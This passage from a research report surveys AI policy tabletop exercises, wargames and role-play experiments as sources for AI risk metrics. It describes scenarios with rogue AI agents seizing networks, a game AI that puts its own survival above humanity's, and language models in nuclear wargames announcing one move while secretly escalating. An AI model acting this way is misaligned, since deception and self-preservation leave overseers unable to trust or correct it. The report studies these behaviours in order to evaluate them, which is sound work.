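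Avin and colleagues then added rules for AI research, which made patterns across games easier to see. Eight players hold posts in the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent, with two players in each. In each turn they negotiate and then choose public and secret actions. A technology tree shows which technologies players must develop before others, and which products each technology makes possible. Players assign units of "talent" to a project and roll one die per unit to see whether it succeeds. A number called "world chaos" tracks global instability, including the side effects of AI.

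The game takes four to five hours to play, usually with four teams representing governments and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. At four to five hours each, the 110 games needed for the hospital experiment would take about 500 hours of play.

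Between September 2020 and July 2024, facilitators ran 43 games totaling almost 200 hours. Players repeatedly stole model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the algorithmic secrets behind them. They also fought over computing power, and no team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns.

These patterns rest on the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game. People tend to remember a dramatic theft better than a quiet turn, and the facilitators helped decide which thefts succeeded. The absence of delays is easier to remember correctly, because a single exception would have stood out. If the 43 games were independent, seeing no delays would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% of games. But that rate applies to the game, where a team that holds a system back for one of the four to eight turns loses between an eighth and a quarter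 of its playing time. Players may also take more risks when no one can be hurt. Avin and colleagues noted in 2020 that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had proved destabilising. This agrees with the later finding, but it comes from the same designers and much the same game.

Even so, the thefts point to a weakness in how companies use capability metrics. A company usually interprets a score for the deployment it has planned, with its own filters and monitoring. If someone steals the weights, the thief has the same capability without those safeguards, and no new deployment decision prompts the company to reassess the score. A useful companion metric would be the time and money a hired team of intruders needs to copy the weights. The contests over computing power are a reason to track how much each developer controls, since this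 limits how many copies of a model it can run and how fast it can train the next one.

In the 2020 technology tree, advances in a few underlying technologies realistically opened up more products than players could think through, and some players chose at random. The tree was less realistic in treating each product as a separate project that needed its own talent. Today, a single training run produces a large language model that can translate, program and find software flaws, so a metric for one product line would miss much of what a new model can do. The published rules also rationed talent but not computing power, although players in the early free-form games had already tried to expand or interfere with AI hardware.

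### A cyberattack on Los Angeles

RAND, a US research organisation, runs a series of shorter exercises called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 10 to 16 people play the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In each of two turns, an expert briefs the participants, who then ask questions and discuss what to recommend. The scenario is set only 12 to 18 months ahead, so participants can assume that politics and the weak points in infrastructure are much as they are now. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later search the notes for the issues that decisions depended on.

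In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government has traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

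Participants in all four runs tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the answer would change what they recommended. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI agent would require immediate cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States would struggle to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

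They had no reliable way to trace the agents to an origin or an owner. They also couldn't tell whether the incident was an accident or a deliberate attack, and identifying the owner wouldn't have settled this, since the owner might have lost control of the agents. They didn't know which vulnerability the attack had used or how many other systems shared it. The government would have depended on the private owners and operators of the affected networks to learn how the AI was behaving.

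These kinds of evidence differ in how much they would help. Suppose officials think there is a 50% probability that China is responsible, 20% that terrorists are and 30% that a rogue agent is. Investigators then discover that the agents run on a model that anyone can download. If that is equally likely under all three explanations, the probabilities do not change. Next, investigators find that the agents receive no commands from outside. Suppose this would be true of 90% of rogue agents but 10% of agents sent by a government or terrorist group. The probability of a rogue agent rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.05 + 0.02), or 79%, and the probability that China is responsible falls to 15%.

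Testers can measure before a crisis how well investigators can trace an attack to its source. They could stage attacks with AI agents on a closed network and record how often investigators name the right source, how long they take, and which records they need. Companies could then report whether they keep those records for the agents they run. A hacking benchmark score could not replace these tests, because a state, a criminal group and a rogue agent could all be using equally capable models.

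The scenario's design partly produced the demand for attribution. The scenario left the culprit unidentified and made the response to that uncertainty one of the first-turn decisions, so participants were bound to discuss it. The more informative finding is that participants preferred incompatible responses, which makes the missing information valuable. Better attribution would not have changed every decision, because participants also identified some measures they would take whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

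Participants in all four runs also wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were in use, which were most at risk, or what a shutdown would do to the people who depended on them. These gaps suggest simple metrics, such as the share of connected robots and vehicles that someone can switch off when their software is compromised, and how long a water company can operate by hand.

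Smith and colleagues counted 50 participants across the four runs. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. In the third run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. The results therefore describe what people interested in AI policy wanted to know more than what a real committee would ask for. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which is sensible when the aim is a better discussion but makes differences between the groups harder to interpret. Participants in two runs dwelt on how the public would react, and participants in only one run pointed out that the rogue agent would probably have compromised their telephones. That concern is still important, because most of the other plans depended on being able to reach people.

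### An AI-made virus

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of exercises in the same series, with ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The participants, who included senior officials, analysts and specialists, put better biological surveillance and early warning first among the capabilities they needed. They also proposed monitoring the spread of such weapons.

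Early warning is easy to measure, for example as the number of days between the first infection and the first alert. A shorter delay would also help against a natural virus, so it is worth measuring even if AI turns out to contribute little. For the same reason, the delay doesn't measure how dangerous a particular model is.

Participants also disagreed about whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". This is close to a question about uplift, and a trial could settle part of it. If AI helps trained virologists work twice as fast without helping amateurs, the number of people who could make a virus stays about the same, but if it lets amateurs succeed, that number might grow a thousandfold. A trial would have to report results separately for beginners and specialists, because an average over all participants could hide the difference.

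What participants ask for depends on when the scenario begins. When a virus is already spreading, a hospital's warning system is far more useful than the test results of the model that helped design it. If the scenario had begun a month before the model's release, the same participants might well have asked for those results first. Some of the Day After exercises include a backcasting discussion, in which participants consider what could have prevented the crisis. This discussion is the natural place to ask which measurement would have given a warning in time, and whether anyone would have acted on it.

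RAND has more data than these two reports contain. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers another scenario, Two Moonshots, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI claims to have run hundreds of simulations. In October 2025, Girven, who worked on the virus exercises, announced that RAND would eventually combine findings from different scenarios. A combined analysis could show which kinds of information participants request regardless of the crisis, and these would be better candidates for regular measurement than information requested in only one scenario.

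### Three European cabinets

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports the results of exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis over AI-enabled cyberattacks. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed the exercises using RAND's two-turn format.

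In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, to carry out cyberattacks on a large scale. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints.

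The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a more ordinary problem for the police and security agencies. Afterwards they wanted governments to agree in advance on escalation thresholds that would settle the matter. It is hard to choose what those thresholds should measure. If attacks on 20 organisations a week double every week, they exceed 200 a week within a month, so a threshold based only on the weekly number would miss the early weeks, when responding takes the least effort. A rise from one victim to four would trigger a threshold based on growth alone. A workable rule would probably need both, along with some measure of severity, such as how many hospitals have had to turn patients away.

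A threshold of this kind, unlike those in companies' safety frameworks, determines when a government treats attacks as an emergency. It can therefore rely on counts of victims, which arrive too late for a decision about releasing a model. The exercises don't show that agreed thresholds would have led to better or faster decisions, because no session had them. One could test the effect on speed at modest cost by giving half of the groups a threshold and comparing how long groups with and without one take to decide.

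The officials also wanted reviews of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. Without that baseline, they couldn't decide which systems to protect first. A review might record the share of hospitals and power companies that run software with publicly known flaws, and how many days they take to fix those flaws. Repeating the review each year would show whether defences were keeping up with attackers' tools.

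Another request was for technical staff who could evaluate models without relying on the developer. In the exercise, the government had only the developer's voluntary risk assessment, which might be biased, and couldn't judge how far to trust it. Shamir and colleagues connect this to the flow of information, and suggest that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to ask for more information. If independent testers repeated some of the developer's evaluations, the size of the disagreement would help governments judge how far to trust the rest. A company whose figures were regularly lower than the testers' would deserve less trust on the evaluations that nobody repeated.

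The second turn is the most useful part for choosing metrics. While FlowGPT is the problem, a government can ask how many accounts the developer has closed, how often the model refuses a criminal's request, and how quickly the developer notices abuse. When people run a model on their own computers, there are no closed accounts to count, and the refusal rate holds only until someone removes the refusals. The government can still test the model's capabilities and review the country's defences. Before relying on any deployment metric, an evaluator could ask what would replace it if an equally capable open-weight model appeared. The evaluator could also estimate how long such a model will take to appear, because that limits how long a safeguard on the original model can contain the risk.

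### Playing the AI

Human players respond to AI in all these games, but in the exercise run by the AI Futures Project, one of them plays the AI. The group published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes one session in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*. It had a dozen players, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covers a few months. The AI's abilities grow at the pace set by the forecast, and dice rolled at the start decide its values. In Adler's game, the dice produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's if it had to choose.

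Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's. The exercise may therefore underestimate what a superintelligence could do, while the fixed pace of progress may exaggerate how soon it could do it. The dice also make the AI's abilities independent of its values, so players can't use a capability score to predict whether the AI will betray anyone. This independence is an assumption of the game, but it correctly implies that players need to measure propensities separately and early, before the AI can hide its values.

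Because the dice fix the right answer before play begins, an organiser could run an unusually clean experiment by giving some teams the results of a simulated test for misaligned values and seeing whether they deploy fewer misaligned systems. The organiser would still have to invent the test's accuracy, but the experiment could show how accurate a test has to be before people act on it. That would help evaluators decide how much to spend on improving one.

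Results from single games vary with the roles. In one game, an exceptionally cautious US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the cautious government was China's, which had less leverage, and the AIs won easily. Two games are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to ask who could stop a development project and how quickly. Players have also complained that results depend on quick decisions by an overworked game master.

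These exercises also don't provide independent support for the forecast. *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises during its development, according to a secondary account. The later games assume the finished forecast's pace of progress, so if players come away convinced that events could move that fast, their conviction isn't evidence for the forecast.

### Other exercises of 2025 and 2026

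The results of several other exercises are harder to turn into measurements. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held an exercise on AI and biology at the 2025 Munich Security Conference with senior figures from government, industry and research. NTI (2025) argues that institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention lack the capabilities and agility to handle the risk. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, held a full day of scenario work on AI and national security. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, describes its findings as preliminary and urges governments to begin assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

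At US Army Cyber Command, General Eubank wrote down 19 lessons, none of which was a product to buy, according to Breaking Defense. The most important, in his view, was that the command must decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. That decision could be expressed as a threshold. For example, an agent might isolate an infected computer within seconds, where a person takes two hours, but also cut off a healthy computer once in every 200 cases. To decide whether to let it act alone, commanders need to know how often it acts wrongly, how much damage each wrong action does, and how much damage attackers do in two hours. A test of how well the agent detects intruders would provide only part of this information.

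### The quantities that emerged

Participants in these exercises mostly named needs, such as better attribution, without saying how to measure them. The metrics below are possible ways to do so.

| | What the exercises brought up | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | How much AI helps people make biological weapons (virus exercises) | Success with and without AI, for beginners and specialists separately |
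| | Capabilities as independent testers find them (European exercises) | Disagreement between the developer's results and the testers' |
| | The AI's goals (Los Angeles and AI Futures Project) | Rate of disobedient or self-preserving actions in tests |
| **Its deployment** | Theft of weights (Intelligence Rising) | Time and money a hired team needs to copy them |
| | Control of computing power (Intelligence Rising) | Computing power available to each developer |
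| | Origin and owner of agents (Los Angeles) | Share of staged attacks that investigators trace correctly, and the time taken |
| | Open-weight competitors (European exercises) | Months until an equally capable open-weight model appears |
| | Agents acting alone (US Army Cyber Command) | Rate and cost of wrong actions |
| **Society's defences** | Exposure of infrastructure (Los Angeles and European exercises) | Share of essential systems with known flaws, and days to repair them |
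| | Ability to shut systems down (Los Angeles) | Share of machines that someone can disconnect, and for how long services can run without them |
| | Early warning of an outbreak (virus exercises) | Days from first infection to first alert |

Some of these quantities fit more than one category. Tracing an agent, for instance, depends on both its operator's records and the investigators' skill. The quantities for society's defences don't measure an AI system, but forecasters need them to interpret the metrics that do.

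Only three of the eleven rows concern properties of the model itself, although companies' thresholds rely mainly on these. Most of the participants played governments, which control defences and can do little about a model's training, and most of the stories began after the harm had started. The low count is therefore not evidence that capability tests matter less than the companies think. A group of developers deciding whether to release a model would probably have produced a different list.

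The American and European exercises both led to calls for better government capacity to analyse AI models. This agreement is encouraging, but RAND helped to run both exercises and used the same format, with an attack already under way in the first turn. The evidence would be stronger if an exercise with different designers and a different starting point led to a similar call.

None of these programmes measured an AI system beforehand and then checked whether the measurement predicted harm, and adjudication would have determined any harm inside a game anyway. As a partial test, Smith and colleagues proposed rerunning the Los Angeles scenario with participants who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, to see how much each capability helps. If RAND randomly assigned comparable groups to the old and new versions, it could find out whether the information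 participants asked for would change their decisions.

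## Controlled experiments on role-play, scenarios and wargames

The crises in the AI exercises were fictional, so nobody could check whether real officials would have decided as the players did. In their experiments, the forecasting researchers J. Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green used real conflicts whose outcomes they knew, and tested whether people acting out each conflict would reach the same decision as the real parties.

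### Role-play against game theory and guessing

To forecast a conflict by role-play, an administrator asks people to play the parties and uses their decision as the forecast (Armstrong 2001, *Role Playing*). *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green 2002) gives the example of Contact Energy, a New Zealand company whose executives role-played the managers of electricity generators trading in a new market. The executives ignored the players' behaviour because it was so unlike what they expected of the market, but a manager later admitted that the role-play had predicted what happened. People tend to tell such stories when the forecast came true, so Green set up a comparison.

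Green used six conflicts and gave everyone the same written material, including a list of three to six possible decisions. In the role-plays, most participants were university students. Each took one role, read about the conflict as it stood before the decision, and met the rest of the group. They negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time, usually within about an hour, and picked the option that matched their result. Other participants with no special knowledge read the material and picked the option they thought most likely (unaided judgement). Green also emailed 558 game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice, and 21 of them sent forecasts.

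The table shows the share of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Picking at random | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17% | 5% (39) | 6% (18) | 29% (14) |
| Philco's proposal for commercial cooperation | 33% | 5% (42) | 31% (13) | 75% (12) |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 27% (15) | 29% (17) | 60% (10) |
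| British Steel managers, over new plants | 33% | 29% (21) | 22% (18) | 59% (17) |
| Upjohn's board, over its drug Panalba | 20% | 34% (68) | 84% (19) | 76% (83) |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33% | 68% (22) | 50% (14) | 82% (22) |
| Average of the six | 27% | 28% (207) | 37% (99) | 64% (158) |

Unaided judgement was right about as often as picking at random, and role-play was right more than twice as often. Role-play did worst on the artists' dispute. Only four of the 14 groups chose the actual decision, in which the government gave in, but nine others chose something similar.

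Green's significance tests treat every forecast as separate evidence. But 83 role-plays of the Panalba case are evidence mainly about Panalba. For predicting how well the method will work on the next conflict, the sample is six conflicts. Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six, which would happen by chance once in 64 times if the two methods were equally good. It beat the game theorists in five, and at least that many wins would happen by chance about once in nine times. The evidence that role-play beats unaided judgement is therefore fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that it beats game theorists.

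Panalba is the exception, and also the only case in which the opposing party, the drug's consumers, was absent. Armstrong's commentary *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) considers only the conflicts in which people with opposing roles interacted. In those, the game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance, and role-play was right 61% of the time. Excluding Panalba makes sense because a role-play without an opponent doesn't test the interaction that is supposed to make the method work. However, Armstrong excluded it after seeing the results, and doing so favours role-play because Panalba was the game theorists' best case.

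*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reused five of the conflicts and added three. Role-play was right in 62% of 105 forecasts, compared with 31% of 102 for game theorists and 32% of 357 for students using unaided judgement, so the game theorists no longer did better than unaided judgement.

A simpler alternative to role-play would be to ask forecasters to put themselves in each party's position. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested this on nine conflicts. In the study, 27 naval postgraduate students made 101 forecasts and 103 second-year students made another 107. Both groups were right about a third of the time, little better than guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The benefit of role-play therefore seems to come from the interaction rather than from thinking about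 the roles. The comparison doesn't quite isolate this effect, because the role-players also worked in groups. A cleaner control would be groups that discuss the forecast without taking roles.

### Objections to these experiments

Armstrong and Green were testing Armstrong's hypothesis that more realistic methods forecast better, and they chose the conflicts and wrote most of the descriptions knowing how each conflict had ended. A writer who knows the outcome may stress the facts that led to it. In the Panalba case, Armstrong made up some details to make it obvious how extreme the case was. But the people using unaided judgement read the same descriptions and did no better than chance overall, so a slanted description would have to help interacting groups far more than people reading alone to explain the difference. Green also had outsiders check the two descriptions he wrote. A chief negotiator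 in the nurses' dispute considered one fair and accurate, and a professor who had worked at British Steel considered the other accurate.

Recognising the cases seems to have mattered little. One role-player recognised the British Steel case but didn't remember the decision or discuss it with her group, and Green excluded a game theorist who recognised the artists' protest.

The game theorists are a weaker comparison than they appear. Fewer than 4% of those contacted took part, and some who declined objected that game theory didn't suit these problems or that the material gave too little information. Five economics students rated how much each forecaster's explanation showed the use of game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. The 37% therefore describes how game theorists forecast in about 40 minutes, and a formal model built with better data might do better or worse. Green's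 forecasters did no better with more time or more experience.

The most serious gap is the lack of independent replication. Armstrong, Green and their colleagues produced all of these role-play results, reusing some of the same conflicts. A team with no stake in the method could choose new conflicts by a fixed rule, such as taking every strike ballot in one country in one year, and collect forecasts before the outcomes are known.

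### What imagining a scenario does to a probability

Unlike Armstrong and Green's role-players, people who build scenarios often estimate probabilities, and imagining a scenario can distort the estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both an invasion and a suspension. Yet the second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

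This is called the conjunction fallacy, and it can affect how people judge any scenario of an AI harm. Adding a plausible motive, a named hospital and a careless administrator makes a scenario less probable but probably more convincing. Analysts who keep the most convincing scenarios would then base their metrics on the best-told stories. Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, as in SaferAI's procedure, gives some protection because the product must fall with each added step, but it doesn't keep the fallacy from influencing the earlier choice of which scenarios to model.

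In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported asking specialists on Canada and Japan to imagine in detail how various possible futures could come about, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying in it. Afterwards, some experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. Experts who drew on many different ideas were the most prone to this error, although they had been the better forecasters in Tetlock's main study. They were good at finding reasons why something might happen, and the exercise asked them to find reasons for each future.

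Dividing all the estimates by their sum doesn't fully correct this. Suppose an expert gives two outcomes a 50% chance each, then imagines three ways the first could happen and gives each 30%. The total is now 140%. After rescaling, the first outcome has 64% and the second 36%, although the expert has learned nothing. Similarly, an evaluator who writes ten scenarios about hacking and one about manipulation may think hacking metrics deserve most of the budget just because hacking has more scenarios.

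Other experiments show a benefit. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building several scenarios, which counteracts the usual overconfidence. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) that scenario planning reduced framing effects, in which describing the same facts as gains or as losses changes people's choices. Neither result shows that using scenarios makes forecasts more accurate.

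These findings are compatible because scenarios make more outcomes seem possible, which helps people who were considering too narrow a range of outcomes but harms those who have to divide 100% probability among several. For choosing metrics, it is therefore sensible to use scenarios to find candidate metrics and to have people who didn't write the scenarios judge how likely those scenarios are.

Taking a role can bias estimates too. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which participants read the same case file and estimated a fair judgement in a legal dispute. Before reading it, half learned that they would represent the complainant and half the defendant, and each group's estimates favoured its own side. In an older experiment, people told they were cost analysts made different forecasts from people told they were sales analysts, although all had identical numbers.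 A player acting as an AI developer will probably rate a model as safer than a player acting as a regulator will. An organiser who wants probabilities should ask for them before assigning roles, or ask people outside the game.

### Wargames with randomly assigned conditions

The hospital exercise proposed earlier would vary one piece of information between teams, and researchers have already run wargames on nuclear and military crises this way. SIGNAL, the online nuclear game that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, puts three players in charge of rival countries. Its designers changed the available weapons from game to game, for instance by adding low-yield nuclear weapons, to see whether players crossed the nuclear threshold more readily. The effects of a strike are set by fixed rules, so only the players' choices count as evidence.

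In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer describe a crisis game they ran with 580 players. Each team led a nuclear-armed country in a confrontation and had either a cyber exploit that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, a known vulnerability in its own system, both, or neither. Vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first, although many strategists had feared that a country unsure of its own command system would do so while it still could. More worryingly, teams with an exploit trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability also made teams more willing to automate nuclear launch or delegate it to lower commanders.

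The game's result contradicted a widely held expectation about which condition is dangerous. An analyst who had chosen indicators by argument alone might have monitored countries' fear of being hacked and neglected their confidence in their own hacking tools. The result comes from decisions in a fictional crisis, but it would be a good reason to add that confidence to the list of indicators.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to AI metrics. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, and divided them into 48 teams advising the US president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon's accuracy as high or low, and whether it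 described the crew as well or poorly trained. Neither made a detectable difference to what the teams recommended. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Teams then responded differently depending on whether China seemed to want escalation or the status quo.

So a performance figure for an AI system, the kind of number an evaluation produces, had no visible effect on how experts decided to use the system. But with about 24 teams for each level of accuracy, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 85% in the share of teams making a given choice. The description of the adversary did change decisions, even in this small sample. Evaluators who want to inform such decisions may need to report what a score means for the situation at hand, and an experiment with the same design could test whether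 that helps.

There is little evidence on whether expertise changes behaviour. Armstrong recommends that role-players somewhat resemble the people they represent, and Green tried this twice. In some of the British Steel role-plays, he gave the main roles to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers. Five of those eight groups predicted the decision, compared with five of the nine other groups. In the nurses' dispute, two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators both predicted the settlement, though neither reached agreement in the time available. Of the other 20 groups, 16 also predicted it. The samples are too small to rule out a substantial difference, but the results don't suggest that an exercise is worthless without senior players.

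### Language models as players

The need to recruit people limits all of these experiments. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, argues that even a well-funded series of games with human players couldn't cover all the conditions that need testing, and proposes AI players as a remedy. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that the best players are often overbooked and expensive to fly in. A language model can play a thousand games over a weekend, but whether they are useful depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

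Lamparth and colleagues tested models as substitutes for people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same Taiwan game as the experts, with 80 simulated games for each configuration. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Here "about as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a lenient standard with only 48 human teams. In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the humans did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon for automated targeting.

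The models failed most clearly at representing different people. Lamparth and colleagues described some simulated players as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in the results. When a model wrote out the team's discussion before deciding, its characters agreed with each other to a degree the researchers call farcical. This undermines the main argument for cheap runs. If simulated pacifists and sociopaths act alike, the variation between games doesn't represent the variation between officials. Eighty games already give a precise estimate of what GPT-4 does with a given prompt, and running more would only make that estimate more precise. Simulated experts running on the same model had a similar problem when estimating risks.

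*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) used models as players without claiming that they stand in for people. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an "accident" replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

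At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation scale was 175 in open-ended scenarios, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 in scenarios with a deadline, which is beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models and six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the rest of the story, because they came with particular scenarios. A known last turn also removes any later punishment, which may make a final gamble look attractive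 to any player.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced. On the final turn, Gemini correctly described this pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Its past behaviour was a poor guide to what it did at the deadline. Payne concludes that testers should measure a model's behaviour with and without time pressure. For an AI agent in a hospital, a tester could compare the rate of unauthorised actions on tasks with no time limit to the rate when the agent is about to fail a timed task.

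No people played Payne's game, so nobody knows how often they would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. The scenarios also encouraged boldness. One told the player that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted that line as a reason to escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the escalation has another cause, because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. They admit that such explanations are uncertain. Their main objection is that games between language models provide data on language models, while wargames exist to study human judgement.

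That objection is sound when models are used to predict what a cabinet will do, but weaker when the question is what an AI agent will do, because the model is then the subject of the study. A game with model players is in effect a test of propensities, and it can produce a metric such as the rate of escalation or the gap between announced and actual moves. The metric would still have to predict how the model behaves outside the game, and Payne's data can't show that it does.

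Both studies tested models that are no longer current. Those that Lamparth and colleagues compared with people date from 2023 and 2024. Payne's are more recent, but their developers have since released successors. Some traits may persist across versions. Payne sees parallels with experiments that he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran earlier on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which previous models from the same three companies showed similar traits over nearly 32,000 decisions. A developer would still have to rerun the test on each new version, but doing so is inexpensive.

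Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames in *Shall We Play a Game?*, paying particular attention to open-ended games, where players can propose any action in words. They report that the field has no standard way to evaluate AI players over long games that include people. They also warn that small changes in the prompt can alter a model's behaviour, that a model's stated reasoning may not be its actual reasoning, and that models tend to agree with whoever is using them. This tendency to agree is particularly dangerous when a model adjudicates a game, because it could confirm the designer's belief that a metric matters.

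Models may be more useful in supporting roles. Panda and Reddie recommend them for drafting scenarios, preparing answers to players' likely questions, and searching hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. Green estimates that ten role-plays cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, and that 40 of those hours go into describing the situation, so help with drafting could save a lot. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, describes another option, in which people play alongside or against simulated characters.

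### From forecasting decisions to choosing metrics

Armstrong and Green's experiments are the best evidence that acting out a situation can improve a forecast. But they only covered situations in which a few people had to choose among a few options, and role-players could make the same choice in a classroom. To learn which AI capability leads to harm, a forecaster also has to know whether a model can do certain things, how many people will try to use it, and how well defences work. Negotiation between students cannot show, for example, whether a model can gain administrator rights on a patched network.

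Some steps in a risk model are decisions, though. In the extortion scenario, a gang decides whether to attack, and a hospital decides whether to pay. An evaluator could have 20 groups role-play the hospital's board and the gang after an attack in which the backups survive but the gang threatens to publish patient records. If the board pays in 15 of the 20, the gang can probably extort money without destroying the backups, and a test of how well a model destroys backups deserves less of the budget. This use is close to what Armstrong and Green tested, since it involves two parties, opposed interests and a short list of outcomes. Nobody has yet checked how accurately role-play predicts ransom decisions, but evaluators could check it against past cases.

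Rare harms are harder to forecast than the six conflicts, where one of a few listed decisions was certain to occur and the method only had to pick it. A catastrophe may have a yearly chance of one in a thousand, and picking the right option 60% of the time does not show that a method can distinguish that chance from one in a hundred. Role-play could help an evaluator decide which human choices to include in a risk model and estimate roughly how people tend to make them, but the probabilities of the technical steps have to come from tests of the AI system.

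## Past exercises and expert-chosen indices compared with later events

Experts in other fields have used risk models, exercises and indices to name the quantities that would matter in a reactor accident, a flood or a pandemic, and in four cases the event later happened.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study used fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely American nuclear plants were to melt down and how much harm a meltdown would do. The summary, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described the risks to the public as "comparatively small". Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible".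 It also objected to the "soothing tones" of an executive summary that ignored the uncertainty in the probabilities. The NRC accepted the criticism and told its staff to use such methods with caution.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that mechanical malfunctions had started the accident and that human errors had made it much worse. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency supply. The 1975 analysts had listed both small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to a meltdown.

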